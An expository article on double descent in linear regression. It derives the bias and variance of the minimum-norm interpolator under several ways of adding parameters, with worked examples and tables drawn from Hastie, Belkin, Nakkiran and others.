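# When adding parameters keeps lowering test error in linear regression: double descent and effective dimension

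## Linear regression with as many parameters as data points, and more

Linear regression predicts a number, the response, from a list of other numbers, the features. It multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the products. The coefficients are the model's parameters, and they are chosen so that the predictions match a set of known cases, the training data. Textbooks have long advised keeping the number of parameters, p, well below the number of data points, n, because a model with almost as many parameters as data points starts to fit random variation in the training data and then predicts new cases badly.

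That advice is sound up to p = n. Beyond that point the model can fit the training data exactly, including the noise. Even so, test error often falls at first, peaks near p = n, and then falls again as p grows, a pattern called double descent. How far the second fall goes depends on the data. In some problems the error keeps falling as parameters are added and ends up small. In others it stops falling early, or levels off no lower than the error from always predicting zero. A common explanation is that a steady fall requires data of low effective dimension (roughly, data that vary strongly in only a few directions) in a space of high ambient dimension, where many other directions carry at least a little variation. Linear regression is simple enough to test this explanation with exact formulas.

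### Least squares and its errors

Suppose that the response follows the rule y = xᵀβ + ε, where x is the vector of features, β the vector of true coefficients and ε random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Stack the n training feature vectors as the rows of a matrix X with n rows and p columns, and put the n responses in a vector y. Least squares picks the coefficient vector b that makes the sum of squared misses, ‖y − Xb‖², as small as possible. Setting the gradient to zero gives the normal equations:

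XᵀXb = Xᵀy

When p ≤ n and no feature is an exact combination of the others, these have a single solution, β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

We judge a fit by its test error, the expected squared error in predicting the response of a new data point. No method can bring it below σ², the variance of the noise in that response. The excess error is the test error minus that of the best linear predictor on the features in the model. If the model includes every relevant feature, the best predictor uses β itself and has test error σ². If the features are also uncorrelated and have variance one, the excess error is ‖β̂ − β‖², the squared distance between the fitted and the true coefficients.

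Excess error has two sources. Hold the training features fixed and imagine redrawing the noise many times. The average of the resulting fits may miss β, and the cost of that miss is the bias. Single fits also scatter around their average, and the cost of the scatter is the variance. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, write the two as

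bias = βᵀΠΣΠβ  and  variance = (σ²/n) · tr(Σ̂⁺Σ).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, and Σ̂ = XᵀX/n is the sample covariance, its estimate from the training data. The sign ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues of a matrix and leaves the zero ones at zero. Π is the projection onto the directions in which no training point has any component. With p ≤ n there are normally no such directions, so the bias is zero and all of the excess error is variance. With p > n there are always at least p − n of them, and the fit misses whatever part of β lies along them. (Conventions differ a little. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, averages over the training features as well as the noise, which moves part of this loss from the bias into the variance. The total is the same.)

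### Many exact fits, and the shortest of them

Once p exceeds n, the system Xb = y has more unknowns than equations, so there are non-zero vectors v with Xv = 0. Adding any such v to an exact fit gives another exact fit. For example, with one data point that has features (3, 4) and response 10, the coefficients (1.2, 1.6), (−2, 4) and (10/3, 0) all fit exactly, as does every other point on the line 3b₁ + 4b₂ = 10. All of them fit the training data equally well, but on a new point with features (1, −1), the first three predict −0.4, −6 and 3.3.

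So one needs a rule for choosing. The usual choice is the minimum-norm interpolator: of all coefficient vectors that fit the training data exactly, the one of smallest Euclidean length. In the example it is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, against 4.5 and 3.3 for the other two. In general, when the rows of X are linearly independent,

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on the squared length of the coefficients, and its solution approaches this one as the weight on the penalty shrinks to zero.

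Gradient descent started from zero converges to the same vector, the shortest exact fit. Each step replaces b by b + tXᵀ(y − Xb), where t is the step size. The added term is a combination of the rows of X, so b stays in the span of those rows. If t is at most one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, b converges to a least-squares solution b*, which is an exact fit when p > n and the rows are independent. Any other exact fit has the form b* + v with Xv = 0 and v ≠ 0. Then v is perpendicular to every row of X, and hence to b*, which is in their span. By Pythagoras, ‖b* + v‖² = ‖b*‖² + ‖v‖², which is larger than ‖b*‖².

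### Why the error peaks at p = n

For uncorrelated features of variance one, the variance formula above becomes σ²/n times the sum of 1/μ over the non-zero eigenvalues μ of the sample covariance. A single μ close to zero makes the variance very large. Such an eigenvalue corresponds to a direction in which the training points barely differ, so fitting noise along that direction requires very large coefficients.

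Suppose there are two data points and all the true coefficients are zero, so the responses are pure noise, +1 for the first point and −1 for the second. Feature one is 1 for both points, feature two is 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second, and feature three is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. With feature one alone, least squares predicts the average response, which is zero. With the first two features, only one choice of coefficients fits the data exactly. The first point requires b₁ = 1, and the second then requires 1 + 0.1b₂ = −1, so b₂ = −20. With all three features, infinitely many choices fit exactly, and in the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, the largest coefficient is only about 2.

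| Features in the model | Fitted coefficients | Squared length | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue of Σ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, −20 | 401 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | −0.97, −0.29, 1.97 | 4.9 | 0.19 |

If the features of new data points are uncorrelated with variance one, the squared length in the table is the excess error. It rises from 0 to 401, then falls to 4.9 with the third feature. Adding a third feature can never make the shortest exact fit longer, whatever the feature is, because the two-feature fit with a zero coefficient for the new feature still fits exactly.

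In general, the smallest eigenvalue reaches its minimum at p = n. McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, derives this from a standard theorem on singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues of XᵀX), but an elementary argument also works. For p ≤ n, the smallest singular value of X is the minimum of ‖Xb‖ over vectors b of length one. Adding a column allows more choices of b, so the minimum can only fall or stay the same. For p ≥ n, the smallest singular value is the minimum of ‖Xᵀu‖ over vectors u of length one. Adding a column adds an entry to Xᵀu, so the minimum can only rise or stay the same. This is why test error peaks at p = n, at least when variance dominates the error.

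Nakkiran gives a geometric reason why the minimum is so close to zero for random data. A data point with p uncorrelated features of variance one has squared length about p, of which only about p − n lies outside the span of n earlier points. With p = 100 and 99 earlier points, the 100th is nearly a linear combination of the others. Only about 1% of its squared length lies outside their span, and the fit has to use that small component to match the new point's noise.

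With a single data point, one can work out the average error by hand. The minimum-norm interpolator is then xy/‖x‖², and if the response is pure noise, its expected squared length is σ² times the average of 1/‖x‖². For one normally distributed feature that average is infinite, because values of x near zero are too common. For two features it is still infinite, but only barely. From three features on it is 1/(p − 2), so noise adds σ² to the error at p = 3, σ²/2 at p = 4 and σ²/8 at p = 10. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, prove the general result for any n. The expected test error is infinite at p = n − 1, n and n + 1, and for larger p the noise adds σ²n/(p − n − 1) to it. This term shrinks as p grows, which produces the second descent.

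Exact fitting by itself does not cause the peak. Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021), in the survey *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*, point out that a method need not show a peak if it avoids inverting a nearly singular matrix. McKelvey constructs wave-shaped features for which the columns of X are perpendicular and equally long at every p up to n, so all singular values are equal and none is near zero when p reaches n. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) reports that a small ridge penalty also removes the peak on both synthetic and real data. Some designs can have several peaks, but uncorrelated features of equal variance give only one, according to *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026), because the smallest singular values approach zero only at p = n.

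### Where the curve came from

The peak was observed before the term "double descent" existed. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace it to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues found it in experiments with artificial data. Vallet and colleagues fitted classifiers by minimum-norm regression and varied the number of data points, whereas later work mostly varied the number of parameters. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved for particular settings that the error falls as soon as n/p moves away from one in either direction. In 2000 Duin plotted error on real data against the number of features, and the curves look much like recent ones.

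Belkin, Hsu and colleagues introduced the name "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018, published in a journal in 2019). They wanted to explain why the neural networks that practitioners routinely trained to fit their data perfectly still predicted well. In one experiment, they fitted a linear regression on random wave-like functions of the input to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The test error followed the textbook U below 10,000 functions and peaked at 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more functions, the error fell below the bottom of the U. The length of the coefficient vector peaked and fell along with the error. Their explanation was that a larger set of functions contains exact fits that are smoother and have shorter coefficient vectors.

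Linear regression was a natural place to look for a theory of double descent, and several exact analyses appeared in early 2019. It is also linked more directly to neural networks, because a network whose weights barely change during training behaves approximately like a linear model with one feature per weight. Double descent has since come to seem less mysterious. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that it is hardly a modern deep-learning phenomenon and shows it in a linear model alongside an image-recognition network. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show double descent. Dar and colleagues exclude the pretraining of large language models from their subject because it often passes over the data only once or a few times and need not come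 near zero training error.

### What it can mean to add a parameter

Every curve of this kind has p on its horizontal axis, but authors change quite different things when they increase p.

Some analyses pose a new problem with more relevant features each time p increases. In the basic model of Hastie and colleagues, β has the same norm for every p, and the model includes all p features. Going from 200 features to 400 therefore makes the problem harder, because twice as many coefficients must be estimated from the same amount of data. Bach (2023), in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, objects that comparing different problems does not give a double descent curve. The calculation is still useful because it gives the error of a model with all the relevant features at each ratio p/n.

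Other analyses keep the problem fixed and draw features from a fixed pool. The response depends on, say, 100 features, and the model uses p of them. If the features are uncorrelated, those left out act as extra noise, so each added feature also reduces the noise. Belkin, Hsu and Xu find that when features are added in random order, test error can be lowest with all of them included. In their example where the most useful features are added first, it is lowest at some p ≤ n. Test error can be compared across different p, but excess error can mislead because it is measured against the best predictor on the included features, which improves as p grows.

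Another way to add parameters is to take more random projections of one fixed problem, so that each parameter is the coefficient of a random mixture of all the original features. Bach proves that this gives a full double descent curve, and illustrates it with 200 data points in 400 dimensions. Because every mixture includes all the features, there is no good or bad order in which to add features.

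With any of these choices, adding parameters past p = n does not increase the number of dimensions the fit uses. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) prove in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that the minimum-norm interpolator makes the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n derived features, which are the data's components along n directions that span the training points. Adding a column to X changes those directions. Whether this helps depends on what the new column contains, so a result for one way of adding parameters may not hold for another.

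### Falling, lowest and small

"More parameters help" can mean that the test error falls steadily beyond p = n, that the lowest test error occurs at some p > n, or that the error becomes small, close to the floor σ² and far below the null risk, which is the error of always predicting zero. People conflate these claims, though one can easily be true without the others.

Suppose there is a single data point, β has length one, σ² = 1, and the model includes all p features. Noise adds 1/(p − 2) to the excess error, as before, and the fit also misses a share 1 − 1/p of the signal, because one data point reveals β along only one direction. The excess error is 1.67 at p = 3, 1.25 at p = 4 and 1.03 at p = 10. It keeps falling as p grows but never gets below 1, the excess error of predicting zero. Hastie and colleagues prove the same for large n whenever the signal-to-noise ratio, ‖β‖²/σ², is at most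 one.

Dar and colleagues show in simulations that test error can descend a second time without reaching its lowest value. They used 32 data points and up to 128 features. When most of the signal was in the first 20 features added to the model, the error fell steadily beyond p = 32 and reached its minimum in that range. When most of the signal was in features 21 to 38, outside the 20 features with the largest variance, the error still fell from its peak, but the best model had fewer than 32 parameters.

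Test error can fall steadily past the peak to its lowest value and still be large. In an example from Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 100 features with equal variance are added in random order, with 40 data points, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. Past the peak, the test error falls until p = 100, where it reaches 0.67, and no smaller model does better. Predicting zero gives an error of 1.04, and the lowest possible error is 0.04.

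## Uncorrelated features, all of them in the model

Double descent has its simplest exact formula when the p features are uncorrelated with variance one and the model includes all of them. The squared length of the true coefficients, ‖β‖², is r² at every p. Hastie and colleagues let n and p grow together with the ratio γ = p/n held fixed, and prove that the excess error settles at

σ²γ/(1 − γ)  for γ < 1,

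r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)  for γ > 1.

The r² term is the bias, the error from signal that the fit misses, and the σ² terms are the variance, the error from noise that the fit picks up. The null risk, measured as excess error, is r².

### The signal that the fit misses

Suppose first that there is no noise. Every exact fit then agrees with β along the directions that the training points span, and the shortest exact fit is zero in all directions perpendicular to them. So β̂ is the projection of β onto the span of the training points, which has only n of the p dimensions.

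If the features are independent and normally distributed, the expected share of β's squared length inside that span is n/p. Rotating the space does not change the distribution of the training points, so the span is equally likely to point in any direction, and the expected share cannot depend on the direction of β. It therefore equals the average share over the p coordinate axes. For any n-dimensional subspace, the squared projections of the p unit vectors along the axes add up to n (the trace of the projection matrix), so this average is n/p. On average, the fit captures r²n/p of the signal and misses r²(1 − n/p) = r²(1 − 1/γ). With 200 data points and 400 features it misses half of the signal, and with 2,000 features it misses 90%.

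The features need not be normally distributed. In the published version of their theorem, Hastie and colleagues assume independent features with mean zero and variance one, plus a limit on how often extreme values occur.

The bias depends on β only through its length. The minimum-norm interpolator treats all directions alike, so a signal on one feature is just as hard to recover as one of the same length spread evenly over all p. Dar and colleagues describe interpolators chosen to have few non-zero coefficients, which recover sparse signals much better. But noise adds an error of order at least σ²/log(p/n) to these interpolators, compared with σ²n/p for the minimum-norm interpolator. At p = 100n, ignoring constant factors, these errors are 0.22σ² and 0.01σ².

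### The noise that the fit picks up

Now suppose that β is zero, so the responses are pure noise. The fitted coefficients are Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, where ε is now the vector of the n noise values. Their expected squared length is σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. The i-th diagonal entry is one over the squared distance between training point i and the span of the other n − 1 points. For normal features, that squared distance is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard normal variables, one for each dimension outside the span, and the mean of its reciprocal is 1/(p − n − 1). Summing the n entries and multiplying by σ² gives σ²n/(p − n − 1). This is the exact result of Belkin and colleagues, and it approaches σ²/(γ − 1) as n grows.

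Below p = n, the same calculation with n and p swapped gives σ²p/(n − p − 1), which approaches σ²γ/(1 − γ). The limiting variance is therefore the same at γ and 1/γ. For example, it is σ² at both p = n/2 and p = 2n.

A rougher argument shows why the variance falls as p grows. When p is much larger than n, random points are almost perpendicular, and each has squared length of about p. To fit the noise εᵢ at training point xᵢ, the coefficient vector only has to contain the small multiple (εᵢ/p)xᵢ, which has squared length of about εᵢ²/p. The multiples for all n points add up to a vector with squared length of about σ²n/p. The fit still reproduces the noise at the training points, because the small contributions from the p features all have the same sign there. At a new point their signs are mixed and they mostly cancel. According to *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, the fit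 stores the same amount of information about the noise at every p above n, but less of that information shows up in predictions as p grows.

The same dilution affects the signal, as an example from Dar and colleagues shows. It has 12 evenly spaced data points between 0 and 1, cosine waves of increasing frequency as features, and a noiseless response, cos(2πx). With 48 waves in the model, four of them match the response at all 12 points, up to a change of sign. The minimum-norm interpolator gives each of the four a quarter of the weight, so the true wave enters the fit at a quarter of its proper height. Three faster waves, which match the response only at the data points, make up the rest. The excess error is 0.375, exactly r²(1 − n/p) with r² = 0.5, compared with 0.5 for always predicting zero. If the response had been noise, spreading it over four waves would have reduced the error.

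### Shorter coefficients, larger error

Hastie and colleagues also compute the expected squared length of the fitted coefficients. Above γ = 1 it approaches

r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1),

where the first term is the captured signal and the second is the fitted noise. Both shrink as γ grows, and Hastie and colleagues describe this as the interpolator becoming simpler.

A simpler interpolator does not always predict better. The table gives the limiting values for r² = 5 and σ² = 1, and its last column gives the error for r² = 1.

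| p/n | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Excess error | Squared length of coefficients | Excess error if r² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 5.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 14 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 14.55 | 10.09 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 4.2 |
| 1.81 | 2.24 | 1.23 | 3.47 | 4 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.5 | 3.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 0.61 | 1.01 |

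Between p = 1.81n and p = 10n, the squared length of the coefficient vector falls from 4 to 0.61, while the error rises from 3.47 to 4.61. Past a certain point, the vector gets shorter mostly because it loses signal.

### The shape of the curve

Below p = n the error only rises. The model leaves nothing out, so there is no bias for extra features to reduce, and the first of the two descents is missing. Beyond p = n the missed signal grows and the fitted noise shrinks, and the slope of the error with respect to γ is

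r²/γ² − σ²/(γ − 1)².

Just past γ = 1 the second term is huge, so the error always falls at first, whatever the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), r²/σ². The SNR determines how long the fall lasts and whether the error gets below the null risk. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is therefore a little misleading when it says of this formula that the error "may decrease" beyond the peak depending on the SNR.

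If the SNR is at most one, the error keeps falling as γ grows but stays above the null risk, as it did with a single data point. The slope is negative for every γ > 1 because σ² is at least r² and γ − 1 is smaller than γ. The error stays above the null risk because the fitted noise σ²/(γ − 1) always exceeds the captured signal r²/γ. The last column of the table is an example.

If the SNR is above one, the slope reaches zero when (γ − 1)/γ = σ/r, that is, at

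γ = √SNR/(√SNR − 1).

At the minimum, missed signal contributes rσ to the error and fitted noise contributes rσ − σ², for a total of 2rσ − σ². For r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the minimum is 3.47 at γ = 1.81, compared with a null risk of 5. The error drops below the null risk at γ = SNR/(SNR − 1), here 1.25. After the minimum, it rises towards the null risk from below.

These limits are already accurate at moderate sizes. With 200 data points and 362 features, the exact formula for normal features gives 3.48. Belkin and colleagues prove that for large n, the error on a single training set is close to the average with high probability.

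The minimum risk among interpolating models, divided by the null risk, is 2/√SNR − 1/SNR. As the signal gets stronger, this ratio falls and the minimum moves closer to the peak.

| SNR | Best p/n above 1 | Error there, as a share of the null risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | none (falls forever) | always above 100% |
| 2 | 3.41 | 91% |
| 5 | 1.81 | 69% |
| 25 | 1.25 | 36% |
| 100 | 1.11 | 19% |

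Without noise there is no second descent at all. The error is zero up to p = n and rises from there.

So in this model the test error gets far below the null risk only when the SNR is high, and in that case it stops falling soon after the peak.

The error is lowest near γ = 0, where it approaches zero. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, any model with fewer than about 0.78n parameters has a lower error than the best interpolating one. Each p here is a different problem, and the problems with few features are easier, so this is not a reason to drop features.

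### The same formula with p fixed

Nakkiran keeps the problem fixed and adds data instead, and finds that more data can increase test error. As n grows towards p, the fit misses less signal but picks up more noise, and beyond some point the added noise raises test error more than the recovered signal lowers it.

With 1,000 features, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the expected excess error is 5 with no data, because the shortest coefficient vector is then zero. It falls to 3.47 at about 553 data points, rises to 9.6 at 900, and is infinite from 999 to 1,001. It doesn't return to 3.47 until there are about 1,290 data points. If the SNR is at most one, every added data point raises the expected error until n gets close to p, so over that range the minimum-norm interpolator does best with no data.

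### A steady fall without low effective dimension

Uncorrelated features of equal variance have the highest effective dimension that p features can have. All p directions vary equally, so none is negligible, and there is no small group of strong directions for the signal to line up with. Test error still falls steadily whenever the SNR is at most one, so a steady fall does not require low effective dimension.

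In isotropic data, the error falls after the peak at any SNR, as long as there is some noise, so the second descent does not require low effective dimension or a low-dimensional signal. *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* (2026), a simulation study, summarizes earlier work as saying that double descent requires both. Dar and colleagues make a different claim, which the isotropic model does not refute. They list low effective dimension among the conditions for the minimum-norm interpolator to predict well, together with a signal concentrated in the strong directions and a large number of weak directions.

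The claim about predicting well still holds. In isotropic data, the minimum-norm interpolator misses r²(1 − 1/γ) of the signal, where γ = p/n. Dar and colleagues point out that the excess error therefore does not go to zero as n grows if p/n stays fixed above one. If p grows faster than n, for example as n², the error approaches the null risk.

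## Uncorrelated features added from a fixed pool

Belkin and colleagues also work with isotropic features, but they keep the problem fixed as p grows. The response is a linear combination of D independent standard normal features, plus noise of variance σ². The coefficient vector has squared length r². A model uses p of the D features and ignores the rest, so a larger model leaves out less of the signal.

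### Features left out act as noise

Write the response as two parts: the included features times their coefficients, and everything else, which is the left-out features times their coefficients plus the noise ε. Let s be the squared length of the left-out coefficients. Because the features are independent, the second part has mean zero and variance s + σ² whatever values the included features take. For the fit it is simply noise. The isotropic formulas therefore still hold, with signal r² − s in place of r² and noise variance σ² + s in place of σ². For p ≥ n + 2,

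test error = (σ² + s) + (r² − s)(1 − n/p) + (σ² + s) · n/(p − n − 1).

The first term is the error of the best predictor on the included features, the second is the signal in those features that the fit misses, and the third is the noise that the fit picks up. For p ≤ n − 2, the second term is zero and the fraction in the third becomes p/(n − p − 1). For p = n − 1, n, and n + 1, the expected error is infinite, as before.

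The left-out signal adds to test error in two ways. Hastie and colleagues call s itself the misspecification bias, and the extra fitted noise it causes the misspecification variance. The variance can be larger than the bias. With 40 data points, 60 features in the model and s = 0.4, the bias is 0.4 and the variance is 0.4 × 40/19, or about 0.84.

Leaving out some features raises test error less when the features are correlated. Hastie and colleagues show that, for normally distributed features, only the part of the left-out features that the included ones cannot predict acts as noise. The coefficients of the included features shift to account for the rest.

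Treating left-out features as noise is less safe when the features have a regular structure. Transtrum, Hart and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized aliasing explains double descent and informs model design*, keep the left-out features as definite functions and calculate how they distort the fitted coefficients. In signal processing, aliasing occurs when a fast wave sampled at too few points looks exactly like a slow one. Left-out features can be mistaken for included ones in the same way. The distortion is X⁺Wθ, where W holds the left-out features at the training points and θ their coefficients. The matrix X⁺W does not depend on the responses, so one can compute it before measuring them. Generically the distortion is largest at p = n, which gives the usual peak. In Transtrum and colleagues' data on the formation energies of alloys, it produces several peaks, and p = n has no visible effect.

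### Features in random order

Suppose the features enter the model in random order. Every feature is then equally likely to be among the first p, so on average the model includes r²p/D of the signal and leaves out r²(1 − p/D). The missed part of the included signal is r²(p/D)(1 − n/p), which is r²(p − n)/D. Substituting these into the formula gives the result of Belkin and colleagues for p ≥ n + 2:

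test error = [r²(1 − p/D) + σ²] · (1 + n/(p − n − 1)) + r²(p − n)/D.

The signal that the model leaves out and the included signal that the fit misses add up to r²(1 − n/D), which does not depend on p. Regrouping the terms gives

test error = σ² + r²(1 − n/D) + [r²(1 − p/D) + σ²] · n/(p − n − 1).

Past the threshold, the fit captures the same amount of signal, r²n/D, at every p. A larger model includes a larger fraction of the signal, p/D, but recovers a smaller fraction of what it includes, n/p, and the two changes cancel exactly. Only the fitted noise depends on p. It shrinks as p grows because less signal is left out to act as noise and because the fit spreads the noise over more features. Both effects hold at any signal-to-noise ratio, so test error falls all the way from the peak to p = D.

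The table shows this calculation for the example from Belkin and colleagues, with 40 data points, a pool of 100 features, r² = 1 and noise variance σ² = 0.04. Each test error is the sum of the three columns before it and σ².

| p | Left-out signal | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.88 | 1.72 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.40 | 3.04 |
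| 60 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.93 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

Van der Voort (2022), in the master's thesis *Mathematics of Double Descent*, differentiates the formula for p < n and finds that test error rises with every added feature if the pool is larger than n − 1, so there is no first descent. Each new feature lowers the effective noise by r²/D, but the fit also picks up more noise, which raises the error by more than the lower effective noise reduces it. The best model with fewer than n features is therefore the empty one, which predicts zero and has test error r² + σ².

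So the full model has the lowest error on the whole curve if it beats predicting zero. It captures r²n/D of the signal and adds σ²n/(D − n − 1) of fitted noise. The first is larger when

SNR > D/(D − n − 1),

which is the condition Belkin and colleagues give, for D > n + 1. In the example the threshold is 100/59, about 1.7, and the SNR is 25. Van der Voort simulated the case with the noise at, below and above the threshold, and the results matched. Exactly at the threshold, where σ² = 0.59, the full model and the empty one tie at 1.59.

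Well before p = D, the error may already be below that of predicting zero, but it takes a large part of the pool. Solving for p gives

p > (D + n + 1 + D/SNR)/2.

In the example, that means at least 73 of the 100 features. A model with 60 features, 20 more than the number of data points, is well past the peak but still has higher test error than using no model.

So at a moderately high SNR, the test error can also fall steadily to its lowest value on the whole curve, again without low effective dimension. But it cannot become small this way unless n is close to D, because it stays above σ² + r²(1 − n/D). In the example, this bound is 0.64, sixteen times the noise variance.

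### What the average hides

These are averages over random choices of features as well as over training sets. If every feature has the same squared coefficient r²/D, the curve is the same whatever order the features are added in, but if the signal is concentrated in a few features, the curve for one order can be far from the average.

When the whole signal in the same example is on a single feature, a random set of 60 features includes that feature with probability 0.6. The test error is 0.46 if it does and 3.23 if it does not. The average is 1.57, as in the table, though no model has an error near that value. When features are added in one particular order, the error falls from the peak, drops abruptly when the important feature enters, and then, if p is already above about 50, rises as further features dilute the signal. The average over orders falls steadily because the chance that the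 model includes the important feature grows with p.

Belkin and colleagues bound this variation. It is small when the largest coefficient is small compared with the length of β. They call this situation weak features, meaning that many features are relevant but none matters much by itself.

### When the pool is much larger than the training set

At p = D the model includes every feature, so the curve ends at the point γ = D/n on the all-features curve. This endpoint determines how far the error can fall. There, the improvement over predicting zero is at most r²n/D, the signal that the fit captures.

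| Pool size D (n = 40, r² = 1, σ² = 0.04) | Test error at p = D | Features needed to beat predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 47 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 1.002 | 541 |
| 10,000 | 1.036 | 5,221 |

Predicting zero gives a test error of 1.04 in every row. With a pool of 1,000, test error falls steadily over more than 950 added features and ends 4% below that value. With a pool of 10,000, it ends 0.4% below. The condition on the SNR gets easier to meet as D grows, since D/(D − n − 1) approaches one, but the gain from meeting it goes to zero. The drop in test error would still look large on a plot, because most of the curve's height comes from the peak.

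### The most useful features first

A random order makes sense if nobody knows which features matter. At the other extreme, someone who does know can add features in decreasing order of squared coefficient. Belkin and colleagues call this "prescient" selection, and it goes back to a 1983 analysis by Breiman and Freedman for p ≤ n. In Belkin and colleagues' example, the j-th feature's squared coefficient is proportional to 1/j², and n, D, r² and σ² are as before.

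The numbers come from the general formula. Van der Voort also simulated the opposite case, in which the coefficients grow in proportion to j and the least useful features enter first.

| p | Most useful first | Random order | Least useful first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 14 | 0.12 | 1.40 | 1.62 |
| 53 | 0.44 | 2.34 | 3.89 |
| 80 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

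When the most useful features are added first, the curve has a true first descent, to 0.12 at p = 14, where the model includes 96% of the signal and has nearly three data points per coefficient. The error peaks at p = 40, falls only to 0.44 at p = 53, and then rises again. The first 53 features carry 99.5% of the signal, so later ones add almost none, but each reduces the share of the model's signal that the fit recovers, from 75% at p = 53 to 40% at p = 100.

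When the least useful features are added first, the error falls steeply all the way to p = 100, where it is lowest, because the last features add far more signal than the early ones. All three columns use the same kind of data and the same fitting method, and their errors are equal at p = 100 because the order of the features doesn't matter once all of them are included. The long fall in the last column comes mostly from adding the useful features that the smaller models left out.

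Belkin and colleagues accordingly write in their published abstract that the risk only "sometimes" decreases toward its minimum beyond p = n. But they argue that random selection is the more relevant case for image and speech recognition, where features are plentiful and individually weak, whereas scientists often choose features because they understand the phenomenon. Random selection is a reasonable way to describe not knowing which features matter, but that does not make the full model a good one. In the example, knowing which 14 features to use reduces the error to less than a fifth of the error with all 100.

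*Data coarse graining can improve model performance* finds that removing weakly relevant features before fitting can also improve predictions in a solvable ridge regression model, even though doing so can only reduce the information available.

### An unlimited pool

Hastie and colleagues study a case between the random and the prescient order. In their model, the share of the signal that a model leaves out at γ = p/n is

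s/r² = (1 + γ)^(−a),

where a > 0 sets how fast the useful features enter. The total number of features plays no role and may be infinite. With a small a, a lot of the signal is still missing at p = n. With a large a, nearly all of it is in the model by then.

The table uses r² = 5 and σ² = 1, one of the settings they plot, and gives the lowest test error on each side of the peak. Always predicting zero gives a test error of 6.

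| a | Lowest test error for p < n | Lowest test error for p > n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.00, with no features | 5.91, near p = 15n |
| 1.5 | 5.93, near p = 0.1n | 5.33, near p = 3.5n |
| 5 | 3.22, near p = 0.4n | 4.52, near p = 1.9n |

For a = 0.5 and a = 1.5, the best model has more parameters than data points. Hastie and colleagues prove that this always happens if the SNR is above one and a is at most 1 + 1/SNR, here 1.2. Under these conditions, no model with p < n beats predicting zero, because added features capture signal too slowly to offset the noise that the fit picks up, but some model with p > n always does. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a = 1.5 exceeds the bound. For a = 5, the first features capture so much of the signal that the best model has the classical p < n.

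Where the overparameterized model does better, the margin is small. For a = 1.5, its lowest error is 5.33, compared with 6 for predicting zero and 1 for a perfect fit. The error then rises again, reaching 5.64 at p = 10n and continuing towards 6.

This rise does not depend on the formula for s, because the captured signal is at most r²n/p regardless of the order in which features are added. If the pool is infinite, this bound goes to zero as p grows, and test error returns to that of predicting zero. As in the model with all features included, the error never falls below that value if the SNR is at most one. Random selection from a finite pool avoids the rise only because the pool runs out before the rise starts.

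Van der Voort tried an infinite pool in which the j-th feature has coefficient e⁻ʲ. A uniform random choice from infinitely many features is impossible, so the random selection favoured the early features. The test error curve had a peak and a second descent, but its lowest point was at p < n.

### Waves as features

The second model of Belkin and colleagues replaces normally distributed features with the D waves of the discrete Fourier transform, which are perpendicular to each other over D evenly spaced positions on a circle. The unknown function is a combination of all D waves, with random coefficients of equal expected size and total squared length one. Each position is in the training set with probability n/D, and each wave is in the model with probability p/D. There is no noise. The error is the squared distance between the fitted and true coefficients, with the fitted coefficients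 of left-out waves set to zero.

For p > n, this error approaches

1 − 2n/D + (n/D)(1 − n/D)/(p/D − n/D)

as n, p and D grow in proportion. It is the same limit as for normal features in random order without noise. With 256 training points and 1,024 positions, the sizes in Belkin and colleagues' simulation, the formula gives 1.25 at p = 512, 0.875 at p = 768 and 0.75 at p = 1,024, against 1 for predicting zero.

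Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, extend the result to noisy data and to p < n. They also repair a step in the proof where Belkin and colleagues assumed that n positions and p waves always give a matrix of full rank, which is false for some D. With four positions, the constant wave and the wave that alternates between +1 and −1 have the same values at positions 1 and 3, so a regression on those two points cannot distinguish them. Such cases do not change the limit.

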